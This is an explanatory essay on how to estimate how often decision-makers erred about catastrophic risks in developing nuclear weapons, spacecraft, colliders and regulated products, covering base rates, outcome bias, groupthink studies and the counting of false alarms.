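# How often decision-makers make catastrophic errors in developing high-stakes technology: estimates from the historical record

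## What an error rate for past decisions would measure

The developers of nuclear weapons, reactors, spacecraft and particle colliders have all had to decide whether a dangerous project was safe enough to go ahead. Many of those decisions are now old enough for historians and engineers to judge them right or wrong. An error rate summarises these judgements as the share of occasions on which the decision-makers went wrong, out of all those on which they could have.

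The error rate matters because outsiders can rarely check a developer's reasoning. When an operator tells a town that its new reactor is safe, most residents lack the data and training to test the claim, but they can ask how often similar assurances have turned out to be true. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, now give such assurances about their products.

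*When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, from AI Impacts, describes five such cases. The earliest comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that one explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not burn. The physicists were right about the physics, but that does not settle whether Compton was right to accept a roughly three-in-a-million chance of ending human life. Anyone calculating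 an error rate has to specify whether it measures errors in the physics or in the decision to proceed.

### Basic terms

A base rate is how often something happened in a defined set of past cases, before anyone considers the details of a new one. That set is called the reference class, and its cases must be similar enough to the new case for the rate to apply. The denominator is the number of decisions, projects or years in which the error could have occurred, including those that went well. Successes are easy to leave out because they don't lead to inquiries, as a failed launch might.

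The evidence for an error rate is the decision record, meaning the documents and testimony that show what people decided, what they knew at the time and what followed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains something close to a template for one entry, which lists the decision, the decision-maker, the purpose and the consequence of error in each direction. Its worked example is a proposed treaty to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence. The listed consequence of wrongly refusing to sign is human extinction. Governments that wrongly sign would forgo the technology's economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and might fall behind countries that stayed out. A full error rate would cover both missed dangers, where decision-makers went ahead although the danger was real, and false alarms, where they stopped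 or restricted something safe.

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, while the largest catastrophes would threaten humanity as a whole, and the record of technology contains no example of one. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts events between these extremes. It finds 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, an annual rate of about 2%. With a threshold of 10% of the population, the estimated annual rate falls to about 0.2%. All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics, and no technology had directly caused any of them. The rate of disasters that kill hundreds therefore cannot be used as the rate of disasters that kill hundreds of millions.

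A catastrophic error is a decision that was wrong by a stated standard and that caused a catastrophe or could have caused one. Including decisions that only could have caused one may greatly increase the total, so anyone reporting a count has to state whether it includes them.

### The outside view and the inside view

Someone who takes the inside view of a project studies its design, staff, schedule and the particular ways it might fail, while someone who takes the outside view starts from what happened to similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, called these the "internal" and "external" approaches. They argued that people rely on evidence about the case in hand even when it is scanty, and neglect what they know about similar cases. They attributed late projects partly to people's poor intuition for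 combined probabilities. For example, a building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large.

*Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman assembled a team in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. The members privately estimated that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had done. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had taken less than seven years. He had known this all along, yet his own estimate had been as optimistic as the rest. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. The episode shows that an expert can know the relevant statistics and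 fail to apply them. It does not prove that the outside view, which forecasts from the record of comparable projects, works, because Fox was relying on memory and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this instance a fluke.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, wrote that decision-makers generally tend to treat each problem as unique. According to Kahneman and Tversky, knowing a case in detail and being intensely involved in it both strengthen that tendency. Both conditions usually apply to developers of a dangerous technology, so the people who know most about a project may be the least inclined to consult the record of other projects.

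A well-known weakness of the outside view is that its result depends on the choice of reference class. Kahneman and Tversky note that a broad class supplies many cases but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one closely resembles the new case but may contain no outcome as extreme as the one to come. Some problems are so unusual that they have almost no reference class. One remedy they suggest is to change the quantity being compared. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated development projects overran their budgets are easier to compare than the projects' costs. An error rate for safety judgements applies a similar idea. A reactor and a rocket have little in common as machines, but we can ask whether the builders of each judged the danger correctly.

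Planners of large construction projects have turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which places a project within the distribution of results from earlier ones. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces its foundations to Kahneman and Tversky. The method does not try to predict the specific events that will affect a project. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate, though it may miss unprecedented outcomes. That limitation is minor for a railway, but it covers the very outcome people worry about with a technology that might threaten humanity.

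### Four rates from one record

Even with an agreed reference class, "how often were they wrong?" can refer to factual judgements, decisions, projects or years, and the answers can differ widely. In an invented example, a space agency approves ten launches over five years, spread across four spacecraft programmes. Each approval depends on five factual judgements, such as whether a seal will hold in the cold. Two of the approvals, in different programmes, are unsound because the engineers got one of the five judgements wrong each time. One of those two launches ends in disaster, and the other nine launches fly safely.

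| Rate | Denominator | Unsound approvals or the wrong judgements behind them | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per factual judgement | 50 judgements | 2 in 50 (4%) | 1 in 50 (2%) |
| Per decision | 10 launches | 2 in 10 (20%) | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| Per project | 4 programmes | 2 in 4 (50%) | 1 in 4 (25%) |
| Per year | 5 years | 0.4 a year | 0.2 a year |

A defender of the agency could truthfully report that its engineers were right 96% of the time, and a critic could truthfully report that half its programmes went ahead on an unsound approval. The gap between these two figures grows with the complexity of the project. If each judgement independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, a decision that needs five judgements has about an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake, and one that needs fifty has about an 87% chance. The yearly error rate also depends on how many launches the agency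 makes. If it made ten times as many with the same care, the yearly rate would rise tenfold while the rate per decision stayed the same.

All ten decisions in the table were decisions to launch, so the table cannot include false alarms, which are launches that the agency cancelled needlessly. Those would have to come from other files.

Real sources contain all four kinds of figure but seldom label them. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, compares how the five major powers of the Second World War handled the same technical questions, which could be used to calculate an error rate per factual judgement. For example, a uranium bomb works only with fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat drives the uranium apart too early. The British and Soviet teams worked this out. The Americans missed it for two years, until the British told them, and the evidence suggests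 that the Germans never considered a fast-neutron bomb.

A decision can be right even if it rests on a wrong factual judgement. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to AI Impacts, Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible without data. By his account, the episode would count as an error of factual judgement but not as a wrong decision. Someone who judges decisions by what later proved true would call the moratorium a false alarm, so anyone estimating an error rate has to define a wrong decision before counting them.

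Fox's 40% is a rate per project. The 2% figure for mass-death events is a rate per year, and so is a National Academies estimate that "hazardous surprises" occur about twice a year worldwide. Its examples include the Bhopal chemical disaster, AIDS and poisoned Tylenol. A yearly rate does not account for how many hazardous projects were running, and several of these surprises did not result from a developer's decision.

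Physicists have confused these quantities in a published safety assessment. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000, a team led by Arnon Dar calculated an upper limit on the chance that it would destroy the Earth, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years." The physicist Adrian Kent objected that the limit allowed a high probability of destruction within that period. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) compares the claim to saying a house is safe for 100 years when it stands on a floodplain that floods once a century. If the chance of a flood is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in 100 years is about 63%.

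### The chance of an error and the chance of a catastrophe

In the invented record one unsound decision in two led to disaster. That proportion is separate from the error rate, and the overall risk depends on both. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the relation for safety calculations, that is, scientific arguments that a feared disaster is impossible or very improbable. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

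P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first product is the risk if the argument holds, weighted by the chance that it does. The second is the risk if the argument fails, weighted by the chance that it fails. A safety report gives only the risk if the argument holds, P(X | A). Suppose that risk is reported as one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues chose these inputs for illustration. They think the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is generally harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw.

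Past errors bear mainly on P(not A), the chance that a safety argument is flawed, and a high value does not by itself make a project dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that a flaw in the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would not imply that the machine was dangerous. The chance of such a flaw mostly sets a ceiling on the risk. Collider safety arguments have failed without any disaster. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes several that later theory undermined, including the argument that any microscopic black hole would evaporate, which CERN stopped relying on. These failures would be included in a count of flawed arguments but not in a count of catastrophes.

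Outcomes are therefore a poor guide to the number of errors. Judged by results alone, the invented agency would appear to have made only one error, because its second unsound launch returned safely. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to measure the quality of decisions, explains that outcomes usually depend on uncertain events that the decision-maker does not control. A decision that was reasonable given everything known at the time can also end in disaster through bad luck.

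### The missing census

An ideal source would list every major safety decision in the development of dangerous technologies, whether right or wrong, with the evidence available at the time. No such list appears to exist. One obstacle is that someone would have to establish the correct choice for each decision, which *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* describes as often impractical even for experiments that researchers design themselves.

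Most existing studies instead collect failures. Minding the Machines' *Twelve Exemplary Case Studies of Technological Disasters* presents disasters chosen from a larger pool to illustrate types of cause. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX crashes to argue that AI developers are prone to the same organizational drift. Studies like these can show how a failure came about, but not how often such failures occur, because they leave out organizations that had the same habits but no accident.

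Famous misjudgements by experts raise the same difficulty. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, reportedly put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% in 1939. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that this may have been a good estimate, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. We would need an unbiased sample of his predictions to tell whether it was.

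The closest thing to a census covers false alarms by regulators. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of health or environmental risks. Only four turned out to be false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. In about a third of the 88, the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

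However, four in 88 is only the share of complaints about regulation that held up. Most of the 88 came from a handful of critical works, and the number of precautionary measures that nobody complained about is unknown. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. They may be right, but the agency's first volume of case studies contained only missed dangers because its editors invited industry to submit false alarms and received no suitable examples. Neither collection was a random sample of regulatory decisions, so the two totals can't be used to calculate the ratio of false alarms to missed dangers.

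Evidence on developers has to come from several literatures that count different things. Research on flawed scientific work gives error rates per paper or per calculation, while accident statistics give rates per launch or per year of reactor operation. Histories of nuclear forces list, usually by date, near misses that a safeguard, a person or luck kept from becoming catastrophes. Studies of decisions in international crises and assessments of AI risk contain judgements about particular choices, often without a denominator. Combining a figure per calculation with a figure per reactor-year requires assumptions about how many calculations a decision rests on, how many decisions a project involves, and how often a mistake gets past everyone who might have caught it.

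## When a past decision counts as an error

When people call a past decision wrong, they may mean that it ended badly, that the decision-makers went about it poorly, or that they relied on a false belief. A decision can pass one of these standards and fail another, so an error rate depends on the standard used.

The standards can lead to different judgments of the same case, even a well-documented one such as the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which Hansen and Tickner describe in detail. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus of 1918–19, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and later explained that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million Americans had received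 the vaccine when health officials suspended the campaign over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

The campaign fails on outcome, since it cost money, probably led to some deaths and prevented no epidemic. It also fails on belief, if the belief was that the virus would return. The process is harder to judge. Scientists knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic, and in the 1957 pandemic most of the vaccine had come too late. But one member of the expert committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, and according to the minutes the committee never really discussed the idea. Many of the scientists Ford consulted felt he had already made up his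 mind. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the decision was not obviously wrong even in hindsight, given the science of the time and the millions of lives at stake. An analyst who faults decisions for ignoring alternatives could judge this one more harshly on the same facts.

Each standard also needs its own kind of evidence. To judge an outcome, we have to compare it with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed. To judge a process, we need to know what information and options the decision-makers had and how they discussed them. We can judge a belief by what turned out to be true, but this is harder when the belief was a probability. Ford's advisers only had to think that swine flu might return, and its absence for one winter cannot show that they were wrong.

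### Good decisions that end badly

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Even if the higher figure applies only to patients who survive the surgery, his expected remaining life rises from 10 years to 13.8, so operating is a reasonable choice. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which nurses read about a colleague's careless work, such as leaving the rail of a patient's bed down. Together the two examples cover all four combinations of good or bad decisions with good or bad outcomes.

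| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | The physician chooses surgery and the patient recovers | The physician chooses surgery and the patient dies |
| **Poor decision** | The nurse leaves the rail down and the patient sleeps safely | The nurse leaves the rail down and the patient falls out of bed |

Within each row, the decision is the same and only luck differs. Of the four combinations, poor decisions with good outcomes are the hardest to find in historical records, because people have little reason to investigate them. The first atomic test, which went ahead after physicists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, may be a case of being right by luck.

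Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the person judging it knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey tested for it by asking 20 students to rate the decisions in 15 short medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The instructions reminded the students to judge the quality of the thinking. In one case, a physician's choice of bypass surgery scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student saw both versions, spaced apart in the list, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Across all the matched pairs, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time.

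The original study had only twenty students, but a much larger replication confirmed its result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, recruited 692 people online and showed each of them only one version of the heart case. Participants who read the successful version rated the decision about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read the unsuccessful one, a larger gap than in the original. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations, although the estimate for this smaller group is imprecise. A historian, like these participants, sees only one outcome, and intending to ignore it is evidently not enough to remove the bias.

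Baron and Hershey distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. Fischhoff's subjects, once they knew how a story had ended, overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to people who didn't know it. Baron and Hershey kept hindsight bias out of their experiment by stating the probabilities. Accident investigators usually have to reconstruct the probabilities themselves, so both biases can make them more likely to find an error.

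Outcomes are still sometimes useful evidence. When we know almost nothing about how an organisation made a decision, Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to presume from a bad outcome, such as a space shuttle accident, that the decision was bad. Decision-makers may also have reason to mislead people about what they knew, in which case the outcome may be more trustworthy than their testimony. A series of outcomes is more informative than a single one. One failure is weak evidence against an engineer's estimate of a 1% risk, but ten failures in a hundred similar projects would show that the estimate was badly wrong.

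### Studies that scored real decisions

Judging decisions by their process has little practical value unless good process tends to produce better results. The best-known test of this connection came from research on groupthink, the social psychologist Irving Janis's term for group members unknowingly adjusting their opinions to fit the consensus. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, such as overlooking alternatives or failing to examine the risks of the preferred option. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with many symptoms tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict.

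Using outside experts kept the researchers' opinions of a president's methods out of the outcome ratings. The symptom scores could still be biased, because people who write about a crisis usually know how it ended. If historians look harder for blunders after a failure, the symptoms will seem to predict failure even where they had no effect.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, challenged the scores using the best-documented of the 19 cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles on the island. He argued that new evidence made the study's sources look incomplete, and he questioned both its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Records of the American deliberations were only then becoming available, including transcripts that Welch and Blight introduced in *The Eleventh Hour of the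 Cuban Missile Crisis*. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Whoever was right about Cuba, Welch's objection is a serious one for anyone scoring old decisions, because if new documents can cast doubt on the score for the best-known case, the scores for obscure cases are even less secure.

The missile crisis also shows that a good process does not guarantee true beliefs. Esser's *Alive and well after 25 years* records that Janis classed the crisis in 1972 as a case where Kennedy's advisers avoided groupthink, unlike the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a conference paper, disagrees, arguing that the advisers worked from faulty premises throughout, including a mistaken assumption about the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.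 These claims could both be true, because the advisers might have debated their options thoroughly and helped to avoid a war while misunderstanding their opponent.

Later work on foreign policy mostly supported the link between process and outcome. A severe crisis might explain this link by causing both hasty discussion and a poor result. Schafer and Crichlow (2002) tested this possibility in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, using 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and outcome ratings from 21 foreign policy experts. Stress, time pressure and other features of the situation made very little difference to the outcomes. How leaders had structured the group and how it handled information were significantly related to them. Schafer and Crichlow (1996) had earlier studied Janis's model in *Antecedents of groupthink*. They traced faulty decision-making to conditions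 such as closed-mindedness, pressure towards uniformity and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership, but found no such relation for the similarity of the group's members, which Janis had expected to matter.

Evidence from ordinary organisations is less encouraging. In *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, Choi and Kim (1999) studied 30 teams facing impending crises and found that symptoms of defective decision-making did not significantly predict how well a team performed. One of the two clusters of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. Thirty teams may be too few to reveal a modest effect. Still, technology developers are organisations too, so we can't assume that a pattern found in presidential crises applies to them.

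Even a perfectly reliable link between process and outcome would not supply a base rate, because a correlation measures whether worse-run decisions ended worse than the others, not how many were bad. Suppose researchers score five crises and find 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 symptoms. The error rate is 60% if two symptoms make a process defective and 40% if it takes four. The correlation between symptoms and outcomes is the same in both cases, because it is calculated from the scores alone. It would also stay the same if every president had shown two more symptoms in every crisis, although decision-making would have been worse throughout.

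The choice of cases also makes it hard to turn the scores into a rate. A list of crises leaves out decisions that prevented crises, and some of the listed crises may have happened only because of an earlier mistake. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to sample from all the important decisions a government made in some period, including the uneventful ones, and set a threshold before reading the files.

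Some failure rates are available for engineering, but they depend heavily on what counts as failure. Aloisio and Marais (2020), in *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, cite a finding that in 2008 only 11 of 72 major American defence programmes were on schedule, within budget and meeting their performance criteria. If failure means missing any of those targets, about 85% of the programmes were failing. But a programme can miss a target even if the government was right to start it, and it can overrun its budget without endangering anyone.

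Aloisio and Marais collected 30 accidents and 33 project failures, ranging from Chernobyl to the Segway scooter, and identified 23 causes, most of which appeared in both groups. The overlap suggests that the two kinds of failure can begin in similar ways. However, their collection leaves out successful projects, as most disaster studies do. They also review 15 detailed case studies by the management researcher Paul Nutt, who traced failures to poor decisions. In one, Disney built its park near Paris to fulfil "Walt's Dream" instead of starting from market demand. The case links a poor process to a disappointing result, but it gives no total number of decisions from which to calculate an error rate.

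### The race for the atomic bomb and the missile gap

The choice of standard matters most where a decision was reasonable but rested on a mistake, and the race for the atomic bomb is a major example. Many of the scientists who joined the American and British programmes did so because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But German leaders decided against a full-scale programme in 1942, partly because they expected it to take too long to affect the war. The Allies therefore had little competition from Germany for most of the war.

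This decision counts as an error if it is judged by whether its central belief was true. Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had helped to start the American effort, took that view after the war. He said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would not succeed.

Ord separates what the scientists could have known at the time from what became clear only in hindsight, and considers racing Germany a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only leader with atomic weapons. German chemists had published the discovery of fission, and its military significance was fairly obvious to physicists everywhere. Germany also had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. As late as April 1942, its physicists were about three months ahead of the Americans in showing that a reactor could produce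 more neutrons than it absorbed. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, later realised that he and his colleagues could have used that result to argue for a much larger effort, but had not. Ord concedes that the race had a fairly predictable drawback, because signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme.

The two verdicts are historically compatible. Germany was not about to build a bomb, but it was a fair reading of the evidence that Germany might build one if nobody got there first. Anyone who records the episode as a false belief has to specify which of these the scientists believed. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were careful about this distinction in the memorandum that launched the British programme, where they proposed working on the assumption that Germany had the weapon or would have it.

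Judging the race by its outcome is even harder. Without the race, the United States might not have paid for such an expensive project until years after the war, and the nuclear age might have begun under different leaders. Ord thinks that the scientists' work, combined with successful Soviet spying, considerably sped up the Soviet bomb. To judge whether a later start would have made the world safer, we would have to guess at events that never happened, including what Germany would have done with more time.

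Whether a decision counts as an error also depends on when it was made. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that Germany no longer had a bomb programme, and he resigned from the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist who left for that reason. The need to deter a German bomb had justified starting in 1941, but it did not justify continuing three years later, when the Allies had better information. A register of decisions would need separate entries for starting and continuing, and the decision to continue looks harder to justify. Those who stayed may have had other reasons, such as ending the war with Japan, but they would have to defend the project on those grounds.

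The "missile gap" of the late 1950s began with a similar fear. American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles, and the air force and the CIA expected it to have several hundred by about 1960. The United States rushed to build up its own force. Khrushchev had boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, but he was bluffing. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, all at one site, when the Americans had about forty.

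The process behind the missile gap was more open to criticism, because the American army and navy had disputed the high estimates and officials sidelined their views, which proved correct. The physicists of 1941, by contrast, had little evidence that Germany was not trying to build a bomb. Both races would therefore be included in a count of false beliefs, but a count of poor decisions would probably include the missile gap and leave out the decision to start the bomb project.

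Both episodes are also hard to classify as either missed dangers or false alarms. In each, an exaggerated fear of a rival led governments to build more of a dangerous technology. If we look only at whether developers went ahead despite the dangers of their own product, we miss the false alarm.

### Counting false alarms

Most critics of excessive caution mean a simpler kind of error, in which an authority restricts a product that turns out to be harmless. The review that found four false alarms among 88 alleged cases first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Bans, restrictions and warning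 labels counted as measures, but further study did not.

The chapter that Hansen and Tickner later wrote prints a verdict for every case, and the verdicts add up as follows.

| Verdict | Reason | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Uncertain or disputed evidence | 32 |
| Real risk | Evidence of a hazard and of people or nature's exposure to it | 28 |
| Never regulated | Somebody raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 |
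| Risk too narrowly defined | The critics had overlooked another hazard | 7 |
| Trade-off between risks | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | A regulator acted, and later science gave high confidence that the suspected risk was absent | 4 |

The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the undecided cases turn out. The real risks, false alarms and undecided cases total 64. If every undecided risk turned out to be real, 4 of the 64 would be false alarms, or about 6%. If none were real, and regulators had acted on each, 36 would be false alarms, or about 56%. These are the extremes, and both are still shares of the cases that critics chose to complain about. But they show that the count of false alarms is low largely because of a rule that rejects complaints when the dispute is unresolved.

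Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, agrees that counting false alarms is an excellent idea but objects to how Hansen and colleagues did it. He argues that they labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. For example, he says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but remain confident that there were few genuine false alarms.

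Some of the individual verdicts look debatable. The list puts the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate among the real risks. It leaves the cattle disease BSE and its human form among the undecided ones, although scientists widely accept that eating infected beef caused the human disease. Correcting doubtful entries could therefore raise the number of real risks as well as the number of false alarms.

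Requiring that a regulator acted also excludes mistakes made by other people and organizations. Hansen and Tickner do not count the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a false alarm because health agencies never restricted the vaccine and kept recommending it. But parents refused it after a small study suggested a link with autism that later research did not support, and many of those refusals were false alarms in the ordinary sense. The rule would also exclude a company's decision to abandon a safe project on its own initiative, which a count of developers' errors would need to include.

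The list also includes nuclear power. Critics had argued that the halt in American reactor construction after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 was needless and made the country more dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that the critics ignored radioactive waste and cost. They also point out that utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975, mainly for financial reasons. This is a good reason not to treat the whole halt as a safety decision, but it doesn't show whether the safety concerns that did influence the halt were proportionate. A comparison that counts radioactive waste should also count the harm from the fossil fuels that people burned instead.

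Even the four accepted cases are imperfect examples of needless restriction. Only two, saccharin and food irradiation, involved restrictions on a product. From 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism later appeared to be irrelevant to humans. The swine flu case was a vaccination programme. The Southern corn leaf blight case was a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn because officials expected the disease to do as much damage as it had the year before. It returned but did much less harm, probably because the weather had changed.

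Hansen and Tickner defend the original reasoning in all four cases. They argue that nobody in 1977 could have known that the finding in rats would not apply to people. They also consider it reasonable that regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The mistake in that case was to delay further approvals after the evidence of safety had accumulated. If decisions are judged by their process, perhaps only one of the four false alarms counts as an error.

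### Why a false alarm is hard to prove

When a developer goes ahead with a project that turns out to be dangerous, people can often recognize the mistake from the damage. But if someone stops a project, the evidence needed to judge that decision may never appear. Supporters can say the decision prevented a disaster, and critics have no record of safe operation to cite in response.

All four accepted false alarms avoided this problem because evidence kept accumulating after the decision. Most Americans and nearly everyone abroad went without the swine flu vaccine, so doctors would have seen an epidemic if the virus had been spreading. Saccharin stayed on sale with its label and became one of the most thoroughly tested substances in the food supply. Scientists continued to feed irradiated food to animals, and the World Health Organization's 1981 review concluded that moderate doses were safe.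 The corn disease came back on its own. None of these decisions eliminated the suspected hazard, as a complete and permanent ban on a new technology might.

The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 passes the same test. Scientists resumed most of the experiments under containment rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, so Paul Berg had decades of results to draw on when he later judged that they had overestimated the risks. If the pause had become permanent, he would have had far less evidence either way, and people might still cite the absence of accidents as proof that the ban had worked. The episode is not on the list of 88, and it would not have qualified anyway, because the list includes only regulatory action and the scientists paused voluntarily.

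Proving that something is harmless is hard, even when it remains in use. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Critics of a restriction have to meet a demanding standard of proof before anyone records it as a false alarm, whereas a visible disaster needs much less interpretation. Few false alarms would therefore be proven even if unnecessary restrictions were common.

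False alarms could also be rare because regulators seldom act without strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner cite slow procedures, legal challenges and pressure from industry as reasons agencies hesitate. An agency that waits for more proof will restrict fewer safe products but miss more dangerous ones, so having few false alarms doesn't show that its judgement is better. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, argues that when scientists cannot minimise both kinds of error, which one they should minimise depends on whether human welfare is at stake. In pure science it makes sense to guard mainly against asserting an effect that does not exist, but that argument is weaker where wrongly declaring something safe could hurt people.

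For rare catastrophes, knowing exactly what would have happened is not enough to tell whether stopping a project was a mistake. Suppose there are 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 times as much harm as cancelling the project. The expected harm from going ahead is ten times the harm from cancelling, so cancelling is the better decision every time. Yet about 99 of the projects would have caused no disaster, and anyone judging by outcomes would call those cancellations false alarms. By the same standard, a developer who went ahead with all 100 would seem to have been right about 99 times, despite making the worse decision each time.

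## Which past episodes are comparable

After choosing a standard for error, an analyst must also decide whose decisions to count. Suppose that half of all new rocket models fail on their first flight, but only 2% of one company's launches have failed. If that company is about to fly a new model for the first time, the flight belongs to both groups, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use. This is called the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, and their rates can differ.

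The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer does this when it looks at a city's young drivers instead of all its drivers. The rule doesn't help with the rocket, because neither group contains the other. The most relevant figure would be how often this company's new models fail on their first flight, but the company may have built only two. Reichenbach thought that in such cases we should draw no conclusion until we had more data on the overlap, but the company has to decide whether to launch.

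Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. People often treat it as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is how often something happens in a class. Subjectivists face it too, although they treat a probability as a person's degree of confidence rather than a frequency. If any consistent set of confidences is acceptable, their theory gives no reason to prefer 2% to 50%. If they add a rule that ties confidence to past frequencies, the rule has to specify which frequencies.

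Hájek thinks part of the problem goes away if we accept that every probability is relative to some condition, because we then need not ask which figure is the rocket's true chance of failure. The chance is 50% given that the model is new and 2% given who built it, and these statements don't conflict. He concedes that this leaves open which figure should guide a decision. Writers on catastrophic risk must also choose between reference classes, and theirs differ far more than the two in the rocket example.

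### Scientists who feared their own experiments

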